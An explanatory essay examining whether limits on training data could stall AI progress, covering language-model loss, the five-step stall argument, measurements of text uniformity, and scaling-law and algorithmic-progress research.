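# Whether limits on data could stop AI progress

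## The argument that data will stall AI, and the terms it uses

In machine learning, programs improve by fitting themselves to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known case. Developers have improved them partly by training them on more text. Some researchers and commentators argue that AI progress will slow or stop for lack of data, because usable text is finite, each additional batch helps less than the one before, and new text increasingly resembles old text. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, puts a shortage of suitable training data first in its list of bottlenecks. It leaves open whether the shortage would stall progress for several years or only slow it somewhat.

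### How a language model learns from text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and averages about 0.8 of an English word. The model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that sets them.

Given the words "The cat drank the", a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, perhaps 50% for "milk", 20% for "water", and a little for everything else. If the next word is in fact "milk", the score for this prediction is minus the natural logarithm of 0.5, or about 0.69. The score would be 3.0 if the model had given "milk" a probability of 5%, and 0.01 if it had given it 99%. The loss is the average of these scores over many tokens, and lower is better. After each batch of text, the training program shifts the model's parameters slightly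 in the direction that would have reduced the loss. A bad prediction produces a larger shift, while a token that the model already predicted at 99% produces almost none.

Developers measure loss on held-out text, which they kept out of training, because a model can score well on its training text by memorising it. Some report perplexity, which is the same measurement on another scale (the logarithm of perplexity equals the loss). A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

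*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of several OpenAI models on a held-out sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. If those figures use natural logarithms, as usual, the typical probability on the correct token rose from about 37% to a little over 45%. This small change accompanied a large gain in ability. GPT-3.5 could do little more than converse fluently, while a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The loss can never reach zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low it can go.

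All this describes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The compute it requires, meaning the number of arithmetic operations, depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text. A standard rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. A developer who is short of text can repeat the data by running several epochs.

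Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities and the later techniques as ways of drawing them out. Pretraining needs huge quantities of text, while reinforcement learning needs tasks with a way to score the answers. The two stages also affect measurements differently. Chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, greatly increases what the model can do without changing its loss.

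### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Machine learning improves mainly through more data.
2. The supply of data grows at a limited rate.
3. New data is increasingly similar to old data.
4. Similar data teaches a model less.
5. Therefore AI progress slows or stops.

The first two premises imply that AI can improve no faster than the data supply allows. Since a supply that grows at a limited rate still grows, they lead to a slowdown, not a halt. The argument becomes severe because new data is often similar to old data. Suppose a developer doubles a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, but half of the added tokens repeat what the first 10 trillion contained. The dataset has grown by 100%, but what a model can learn from it has grown by perhaps 50%. If the repeated share of new tokens keeps rising towards 100%, progress from data approaches a stop, however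 many tokens people produce.

The argument also depends heavily on the word "mainly" in the first premise. If better algorithms, more compute or post-training can drive progress when data runs short, the conclusion could be false even if all of the middle premises are true.

Few authors defend all five steps. Hartmann (2023), in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to defending some of them. He argues against the idea that an AI could improve itself in a runaway loop, and lists five limits on such a loop: compute, algorithms, data, the pace of science, and the unpredictability of the world. He thinks data also limits the first two. Citing 2022 work by the laboratory DeepMind, he argues that extra compute is only useful with extra data, so exponential growth in compute and algorithms alone would make today's models faster but no better. In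 the comments, he adds that unlimited compute applied to MNIST, a small standard collection of handwritten digits, would yield a model hardly better than the best existing ones.

Hartmann then supposes, for the sake of argument, that developers had used 10% of the internet and all books. He writes that a model needs exponentially more data for each equal step of improvement, so the other 90% would bring only small gains. He makes clear that the 10% is a guess, and it is the only quantity of data in the post. His reasoning also allows for a slightly larger gain than he suggests. Going from 10% to 100% is a tenfold increase, and if each tenfold increase brings about the same improvement, this one would help as much as going from 1% to 10% had, though no further tenfold increase would be possible.

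Hartmann then considers recording everyone's daily life with cameras and microphones, but he expects little from it because people have already condensed most of what they know into writing. This is the closest that *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* comes to the premises about similarity, but it doesn't claim that text itself is becoming more uniform. Hartmann expects progress to continue beyond today's level, following an S-shaped curve that flattens out around the level of a very intelligent person who somehow holds all human knowledge in their head.

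One commenter replied that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data and compute, describe a particular algorithm and so cannot rule out a better one. The standard evidence that better ones exist is that humans learn from far less data. A person who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, sixteen hours a day, meets about 210 million words by the age of eighteen, while large models now train on tens of trillions of tokens. Hartmann answered that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, which would make the comparison unfair. He also argued that even a far more efficient learner would eventually absorb everything people have written, and would then have to produce new knowledge through slow experiments in the real world. This second answer partly concedes the point, because it moves the limit from the supply of text to the speed of science,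 which is a separate item on his list.

Sceptics can also cite the gap between human and machine learning. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, another forum post, argues that the case for human-level AI in the near future depends on exponentially growing data and compute to make up for AI's inefficient learning. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* addresses the same worry that past progress relied on exponential growth in training data, which cannot continue. Part of its answer is that progress in software means getting the same abilities from less compute and data. Even so, Forethought accepts that the limited quantity and quality of data already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs.

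*Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) gives the clearest statement of the claim about uniformity. It argues that as machine-written text spreads through the web, training data becomes more uniform, until a large dataset may hold no more information than a much smaller and more diverse one. A very large model trained on it would then overfit, doing well on text like its training data and badly on anything new. *AI Is Eating Its Own Tail*, a post on the blog Planet Earth and Beyond, adds a mechanism that does not require machine-written text in the training data. Google's AI summaries keep readers away from websites, and small sites have suffered most. Sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily views lost 60% of their traffic from Google, compared with 22% for sites with more than 100,000. If small and unusual publications close, the blogger expects both the written media and the models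 trained on them to become "more narrow and generic". That prediction is a guess based on the traffic figures, which do not measure the variety of what is published.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who worry about data often mix three claims: that text is running out, that each addition of text helps less, and that new text is more uniform than old text. Lee Seong-yeop, a professor at Korea University, makes all three in about two sentences in 아시아경제's *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, a Korean newspaper article on AI with nothing left to learn. He says models have already trained on most of the public web. Adding more text now, he says, brings in low-quality material that is duplicated or reworked, so the benefit of each addition is falling steeply.

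Developers run out of data when the amount of text used in training reaches the size of the data stock, which is all the existing text they could use. This is a limit on quantity, so the last trillion tokens could be as varied and useful as the first.

*Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) summarises the standard finding from research on scaling laws that every doubling of data or parameters brings a smaller improvement than the previous doubling. This finding is about learning, and it would hold even if text were endless and perfectly varied. Similarly, a student's hundredth textbook on a subject adds less than the second, even if no two of the books are alike.

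Uniformity concerns what the text contains. Even if the world produced more text every year than any developer could use, most of it could be rewording the rest. Such redundancy can make returns decline faster than they ordinarily do, and *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* also mentions research that identified this "sub-scaling" regime. A developer who adds data and gets a disappointing improvement therefore can't tell from that result alone whether the text was redundant or the model was just further along the ordinary curve of diminishing returns.

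Each problem also has its own remedies. A developer who runs out of text can look for new sources, make synthetic data (text that a model writes or transforms) or train for more epochs. If the data is redundant, adding more of the same won't help, and filtering is the obvious thing to try. If returns are diminishing in the ordinary way, the developer can either spend more on each improvement or look for a better algorithm.

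In *AI models are choking on junk data*, Corso and Cowan (2026) argue that the belief in ever more data was once right, but that the constraint is now good data. They are mainly concerned with robots and self-driving cars, which need data about the physical world that nobody can download. Both have a financial interest in the argument, since Corso co-founded Voxel51, which makes software for curating training data, and Cowan's investment firm has invested in it.

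### Three meanings of "stall"

Like the premises, the conclusion that "AI stalls" is ambiguous. It can mean that training datasets stop growing, that loss stops falling, or that AI systems' abilities stop improving. The first could happen without the other two. With a fixed dataset, a developer can still lower the loss by using a larger model, more epochs or a better training method. OpenAI's measured loss fell steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute.

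A model's abilities can also improve while its loss barely changes. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the OpenAI figures, points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, so users saw nothing like the near-stall that loss alone would have suggested. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to the same data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. There is some doubt about the measurement because the held-out sample is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the series, which can change the scores by itself.

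Even a loss curve that really flattens is hard to interpret. OpenAI expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach its unknown minimum, and expects each small reduction there to correspond to a larger jump in ability. A flat curve might therefore mean that training has stopped working, or that the model already predicts almost as well as possible.

*The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) shows why the meanings need separating. It is one of the more complete recent versions of the stall argument because it combines "peak data", the training of models on other models' output, and growing "stylistic uniformity". Yet it predicts the end of a familiar way of scaling AI, and says explicitly that this need not be the end of AI progress.

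### What would count as evidence

The first premise, that data is the main source of improvement, is hard to test because datasets and compute grew while algorithms improved. A chart showing that models got better as datasets got bigger is equally consistent with the premise and with rival explanations. Controlled comparisons are much more informative. It would support the premise if models with the same compute and algorithm did far worse on less data, and count against it if models improved greatly with the amount of data held fixed.

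Testing the premise that the supply of data is limited means comparing how fast usable data is growing with how fast the datasets developers want are growing. Totals for all the world's data are a poor guide. The research firm IDC, for instance, forecast growth from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to 175 by 2025, as the disk-drive maker Seagate reported, but that total counts everything people create, copy or consume in digital form. Estimates of the text that developers could actually obtain and use would be stronger evidence. The premise would be doubtful if developers kept finding large new sources, or if models could produce useful training data for themselves.

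Showing that new data is increasingly similar to old data requires measuring similarity over time, which is difficult. Satharasi and Iyengar took English Wikipedia pages for each year from 2013 to 2025 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used a language model to turn each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. They then computed the average cosine similarity between pages, where 1 means that two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. The average rose, and their fitted curve starts at 0.35 and levels off at about 0.44. They predict that model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose rare content and then quality, will occur from 2035 on, when the curve reaches "90% saturation", meaning 90% of the way from 0.35 to 0.44, not that pages will be 90% alike.

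Longer texts could also cause a rise of that size. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths. With an embedding model from the same family that Satharasi and Iyengar used, average similarity rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150 words, even though the comments were the same. That increase of 0.16 is larger than the whole rise in the Wikipedia curve. Liu and Shu did not test Wikipedia, and full articles may behave differently from short comments. But a trend in similarity is good evidence of uniformity only if text lengths stayed the same or the researchers corrected for them.

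Which text they measure also matters. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) traces about four-fifths of the growth in pages with AI-written or AI-edited text to peripheral sites, which have few links to well-connected ones. The most central sites have the lowest share of such pages. Developers choose and filter their training data, so the web could become more uniform while training datasets change much less, or the reverse could happen if developers filter badly.

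The premise that similar data teaches less is the easiest to test directly. Researchers can train two models on the same number of tokens, one on varied data and the other on repetitive data, and compare their loss on varied held-out text. The scoring rule gives some reason to expect a difference, since tokens that a model already predicts well barely change its parameters. Only experiments can settle how big the difference is and how similar the data must be before it matters. Texts can also be alike in one respect and different in another. For example, ten thousand solved algebra problems share a format and most of their vocabulary, but a model may still learn something from each one.

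To support the argument's conclusion, evidence of a slowdown would have to come with evidence that data caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how progress could plateau for lack of funding instead. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, the largest training runs already cost around $500 million in compute, and projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue disappoints and investors pull back, progress could slow with plenty of text left unused. To attribute a slowdown to data, one would want to see developers with the money and chips for a larger training run gain little from it because they have nothing new to train on.

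## How far data has driven progress in machine learning

The idea that machine learning improves mainly through more data goes back at least to 2001, when Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research studied how well programs choose the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "to", "too" and "two". Any well-edited text can serve as training data for this task, because it already shows the right choice, yet earlier researchers had all used less than a million words. For *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill collected a billion words and trained five kinds of program on increasingly large portions of them.

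Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in text. The worst of the five programs, trained on about 20 million words, beat the best one trained on 1 million. In an earlier test that stopped at a million words, accuracy had seemed to level off, so researchers could easily have concluded that more text was pointless. In their main paper on the experiment, Banko and Brill (2001) suggested that the field reconsider how it divided time and money between developing algorithms and collecting text.

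Banko and Brill's results also contain evidence that progress depends on more than data. One simple program, which only counted neighbouring words, was among the best with a million words of text and the worst with a billion. In a sample of the errors that another program still made after a billion words, more text might have fixed 57%. It would not have helped with another 42%, because the nearby words that the program looked at did not contain enough information to settle the choice. Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, studied an even simpler problem, estimating how often single words occur, and found that for some words a billion words of text was still too little for a stable estimate.

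In a 2009 essay, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira argued that simple models with a lot of data usually beat elaborate models with less. They thought machine translation and speech recognition had advanced furthest because people were already producing translations and transcripts in bulk for their own purposes.

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, made rapid progress in image recognition possible, and people often also cite it as proof that data drives progress. But the improvement from 2012 to 2015 in the annual contest based on ImageNet came from better networks and more compute. Every entrant had the same 1.2 million training images. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the contest and set off the current era of deep learning. Using only those images, it left the correct label out of its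 five best guesses 16.4% of the time, against 26.2% for the best rival entry. By 2015 much deeper networks had cut the error to 3.6% with the same images.

In 2017, Chen Sun and colleagues, mostly at Google, enlarged the dataset instead, training networks on 300 million images with labels that were generated automatically and often wrong. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, much as it had for Banko and Brill, and larger networks gained more from the extra images than smaller ones did.

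### How fast datasets and compute have grown

The usual figure for the growth of language datasets comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, since updated), a paper from the research group Epoch AI. The paper fits a line to the logarithm of dataset size for about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The datasets grew about 2.4 times a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.0, or about 200,000 times over the fourteen years. Our World in Data gives a higher estimate of three times a year since 2010, and a separate Epoch AI page gives 3.7. That page lists about 11 billion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in 2025.

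Training compute has grown faster than training data. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a factor of 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020.

These two trends overlap, because training compute is roughly six operations per parameter per token. If compute grows 4.4 times a year and data 2.4 times, only a factor of about 1.8 is left for larger models and repeated passes through the data. On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of the growth in compute went into processing more text. This calculation is rough because the two estimates cover different sets of models, but it means that people who credit compute and people who credit data may be describing the same change. For example, Meta kept a 70-billion-parameter version when it went from Llama 2 to Llama 3, but raised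 the training text from 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, which alone required about 7.5 times as much compute.

### How researchers divide the credit

Suppose that a larger dataset alone would raise a model's test score from 50 to 55, a larger network alone would raise it to 60, and the two together would raise it to 80. Data contributes 5 points if the developer adds it first and 20 if the developer adds it second. Researchers often handle this with Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order. In this example, data gets 12.5 of the 30 points and the network gets 17.5. These shares sum to the full gain, but they don't show that half of it required both changes.

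The best-known division for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They gathered published results on three standard test texts and found the information they needed for 231 models: the date, the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the perplexity. They began with a scaling law from DeepMind:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

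L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, which researchers estimate from the results of trained models. E is the loss that no model can remove, the second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data.

Ho and colleagues then added time, assuming that better methods make each parameter and each token worth more by a constant factor every year. They replaced the model size N with an "effective" model size, N × exp(aY), and the dataset size D with an effective dataset size, D × exp(bY), where Y is the number of years since a starting date. If b were 0.7, a dataset would count as twice as large after one year, even with no tokens added.

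They then fitted about 90 versions of this formula. To choose among them, they repeatedly left out one model, fitted each version to the others and checked how well it predicted the omitted result. The version they preferred accounted for about 91% of the variation in the omitted results. It leaves out E, which they could not estimate reliably from their data.

Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two yearly rates, a and b, add up, and effective compute doubles every (ln 2)/(a + b) years. In the preferred version it doubled every 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling several versions gave 7.5 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The paper's headline figure is about eight months, so the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

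If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods improved performance as much as using about 22,000 times more compute would have. Compute itself grew about a million times over the same period, which accounts for a little under two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues warn that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000 times from better methods.

Their Shapley analysis separates the effect of data from that of model size. The table below gives four of its twelve published comparisons. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time, and an LSTM is an improved kind of recurrent network. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer design, which Google introduced in 2017.

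| Older and newer model | More parameters | More data | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% |
| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 63.1% | 29.7% | 7.4% |

More parameters made the largest contribution in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and more data did in none. This is weak evidence against the word "mainly" in the premise, because Ho and colleagues present these percentages only as an illustration, and because larger models usually came with larger datasets and newer methods, which makes the three hard to separate. The last column is also ambiguous. If a 2020 model needed less text than a 2015 model to reach the same loss, its algorithm or its text may have been better, and the method cannot distinguish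 between the two.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) made a similar division for image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, using ImageNet results. They found that better algorithms mattered about as much as more compute. Most of the new algorithms reduced the compute a network needed rather than the number of images.

### Revisions since 2024

Anson Ho has since revised his estimate. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post, he guesses that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. He also accepts a serious criticism from Parker Whitfill that the 2024 analysis assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Without that assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Other researchers still use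 something close to the original estimate. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a halving time of 8.4 months.

Ho's bigger change of mind is about what the estimates measure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient. Their designs are too similar to easily explain a gap that large. He offers two explanations, better data and a few inventions that help more as compute grows, but he is not sure that either effect is large enough.

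Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the second explanation. They changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much compute each change saved. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. The gap between Transformers and LSTMs, however, widened with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 352.

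The other large gain, a factor of 3.7, came from DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers had been training models on too little text for their size. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The second change counts as an improvement in method, but it consisted of using more data, so the distinction between methods and data can be artificial.

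Gundlach and colleagues' total is 3,360 times, and the earlier estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times as large. They list better data as one of several things that could explain the difference. If better data explained the whole difference, it would still account for less than a fifth of the 22,000 on a logarithmic scale. But they ran no experiments on datasets, and their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the result depends on extrapolating over several orders of magnitude of compute.

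A third analysis, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), uses test scores instead of loss. It compares 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and attributes 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. It calculates compute from parameters and tokens, so this share includes the effect of larger datasets. Good datasets are included in developer-specific advantages, which explain 14 to 18% of the differences across all models. The comparison over time probably overstates compute's role, because it uses Llama 2 70B as the early frontier model, when GPT-4 was already available, was stronger and had used about 26 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimates.

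Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, that most progress in the two years before May 2025 came from better algorithms. Its reasoning is that a new model trained with only GPT-4's compute would not be much worse than o3, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it accounts for reinforcement learning, which had become a major source of improvement.

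### New datasets or new ideas

Statistical divisions like these can miss the importance of a new kind of data. The 2025 Freethink essay *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* matches each of four breakthroughs with a data source that developers had not previously used at scale. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, and Transformers from web text. Chatbots then learned from people's ratings of answers, and reasoning models from programs that check answers, such as calculators and compilers. The essay argues that the underlying techniques existed by the 1990s, and that an LSTM or some other design might have learned from the web just as well if nobody had invented the Transformer.

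The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues bear directly on that last claim. If their extrapolation is even roughly right, an LSTM would have needed hundreds of times more compute to match a Transformer in 2023. Nobody would have built GPT-4 with an LSTM at several hundred times the price. The order of events also weakens the essay's argument, because the sources of data existed before the methods and compute needed to use them. ImageNet appeared three years before AlexNet, the web was full of text long before the Transformer was introduced in 2017, and compilers date from the 1950s.

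The essay's best evidence for an upper limit on what any model can learn from a given dataset is that researchers spent about a year adjusting a rival to the Transformer and roughly matched its performance on the same data. There may well be such a limit, but current training seems to fall well short of it. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) describes experiments in which models could look up passages from pretraining datasets while they answered exam questions. On average, this improved performance as much as training with 4.9 times the compute, though only 2.9 times for the largest model. Some of the gain may have come from passages that the models had not seen in training.

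Even so, if progress depends on occasionally finding a new kind of data, as the list of breakthroughs suggests it might, then a smooth growth rate for text is the wrong measure to watch.

### What happens when only the data changes

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge argues, more narrowly than the Freethink essay, that much, but not all, of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. He thinks few recent algorithms have made a big difference, and that the main exceptions, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, depend on good datasets. Ho finds this plausible and points to how much developers pay for data. Surge AI, a data supplier, had more than $1 billion in revenue. However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) left out models trained to imitate stronger ones, which removes one important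 kind of improved data, and still estimated fourfold to eightfold efficiency gains each year.

The most direct test is a controlled comparison by Patel and Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public dataset. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and datasets and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The newest was UltraFineWeb, text that a trained classifier selected from a much larger web crawl as most likely to improve a model.

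Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of 15 over the six years, or about 1.57 a year, well short of the 44 obtained by multiplying the two factors. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of overlap among changes to the model, so multiplying separate estimates together is risky.

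DataComp-LM (2024), a benchmark that keeps the training recipe fixed while researchers vary the dataset, found similar results. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it reports a tenfold gain in efficiency for its best dataset, while most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another. Those experiments used 10 to 1,000 times as much compute as the largest runs by Patel and Han, so the benefit of careful data selection does not seem limited to the smallest models.

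Training Llama 3.1, a frontier model Meta released in 2024, took almost four million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs. They suspect that data selection matters less at that scale, because a small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think their comparison understates the value of work on models, because much of that work was meant to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't show up in small experiments. The choice of tests affected the results too. Training on the Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, gave much worse results than training on OpenWebText, probably because the tests consist mostly of questions in ordinary English.

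These experiments show that better data can greatly improve a model, but they don't support the premise of the stall argument, because much of the improvement came from choosing text more carefully and discarding a lot of it. Redwood Research compares writing a better filter to research on algorithms, because a small amount of code improves every later training run. It compares buying data, or paying people to produce it, to buying compute, because each addition costs more money. Only the second kind of progress requires a growing supply of data. Filtering is limited too, because most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same Common Crawl archive, which contains only so much good text.

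## How the gain from more data shrinks

Banko and Brill's programs gained about the same accuracy from every tenfold increase in text. In most later experiments, the gain shrinks as the dataset grows, regularly enough that a short formula can describe it.

### The first scaling laws

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error falls with more data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For each task, they cut a large training set into portions, each about twice the size of the last, and looked for the model size that did best on each.

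In all four fields the error followed a power law, which means that each doubling of the data cut the error by about the same percentage. A larger exponent means a larger cut. Theorists had mostly expected exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would cut the error by at least 29% per doubling. The measured exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35, which means cuts of about 5% to 22%. Better model designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Transformers seem to be a later exception, because their advantage over LSTMs grows with scale.

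Three years later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported similar laws for Transformers trained at OpenAI on up to 23 billion tokens. The exponents were 0.095 for data, 0.076 for parameters and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the data cut the loss by about 6%, as long as the model was large enough to use it. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that halving the loss by adding parameters would take about 10,000 times as many. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curves had to flatten before the loss reached zero, but they saw no sign of flattening yet and left it out of their formula.

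### The Chinchilla formula

The version that most researchers now start from comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula that Ho and colleagues later adapted:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

As before, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula assumes that each token is used only once, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends it to repeated text. A and B scale the model term, A/Nᵅ, and the data term, B/Dᵝ, and the exponents α and β set how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow.

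E is the loss that remains when the model and the dataset are both infinitely large. Some loss remains because even someone who knew everything about English could not be sure whether the next word after "The cat drank the" would be "milk" or "water". E depends on the kind of text and how it is split into tokens, so a value fitted to web text can't be compared with OpenAI's losses on its own code.

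### Ten times more text

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart in the original paper, and found that these constants fitted them badly. This was partly because the constants had been rounded (β was 0.2849 before rounding) and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

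The table shows the data term under both sets of constants, with the published ones unrounded.

| Training tokens | Data term, published constants | Data term, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 billion | 0.518 | 0.395 |
| 150 billion | 0.269 | 0.170 |
| 1.5 trillion | 0.139 | 0.073 |
| 15 trillion | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| 150 trillion | 0.038 | 0.014 |

Going from 15 billion tokens to 150 billion lowers the loss by 0.25 with the published constants and 0.22 with the refit. Going from 15 trillion to 150 trillion lowers it by only 0.035 and 0.018, respectively. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the second drop is about 2% or 1% of the total loss, because most of that loss is the floor. Unlimited fresh text beyond 15 trillion tokens could lower the loss by at most 0.072 or 0.032.

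The two fits differ by a factor of two on the gain from more data, and by far more on how much larger a model would have to be to match that gain. If the developer of that 400-billion-parameter model couldn't get more than 15 trillion tokens, it could train a larger model on the same text to reach the loss that ten times the text would have given. That model would have to be 4.4 times as large under the refit, but about 52 times as large under the published constants. The refit describes the experiments better, but its standard error for E, the loss floor, is 0.03. That is about as much as the whole data term at 15 trillion tokens, so these results can't show how close such a model is to the floor.

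Both columns are also long extrapolations, since the original experiments stopped at about 500 billion tokens. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined how far off such extrapolations can be. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the same formula in the standard way to four published sets of training runs, including Meta's for Llama 3. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of that spread comes from imperfect fitting, but in an artificial example, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

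The form of the equation is also unsettled. In the Chinchilla formula, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. In the earlier equation from Kaplan and colleagues, a small model gains less from extra text than a large one. *Skaling* (2026) combines that feature with Chinchilla's exponents. On one large collection of training runs, its equation more than halved the error in predicting runs with more data than the runs it was fitted to, though it was only slightly better for the most distant predictions.

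### How much text a given amount of compute calls for

A developer usually has a fixed budget of compute and has to divide it between a larger model and more text. Because training takes about 6 × N × D operations, doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. Making the model 1% larger shrinks A/Nᵅ by about α per cent, and the matching 1% cut in tokens raises B/Dᵝ by about β per cent. The best split is the point where these two changes cancel:

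α × A/Nᵅ = β × B/Dᵝ

If α and β are equal, this equation gives the same ratio of tokens to parameters at every compute budget, so both have to grow by the same factor. Their product is proportional to compute, so each grows as the square root of compute. With a hundred times the compute, the best model is ten times as large and is trained on ten times as much text. When the exponents differ, the best number of tokens grows as compute to the power α/(α + β). That power is 0.49 under the refit and 0.54 under the published constants, so the square root is a good approximation in both cases.

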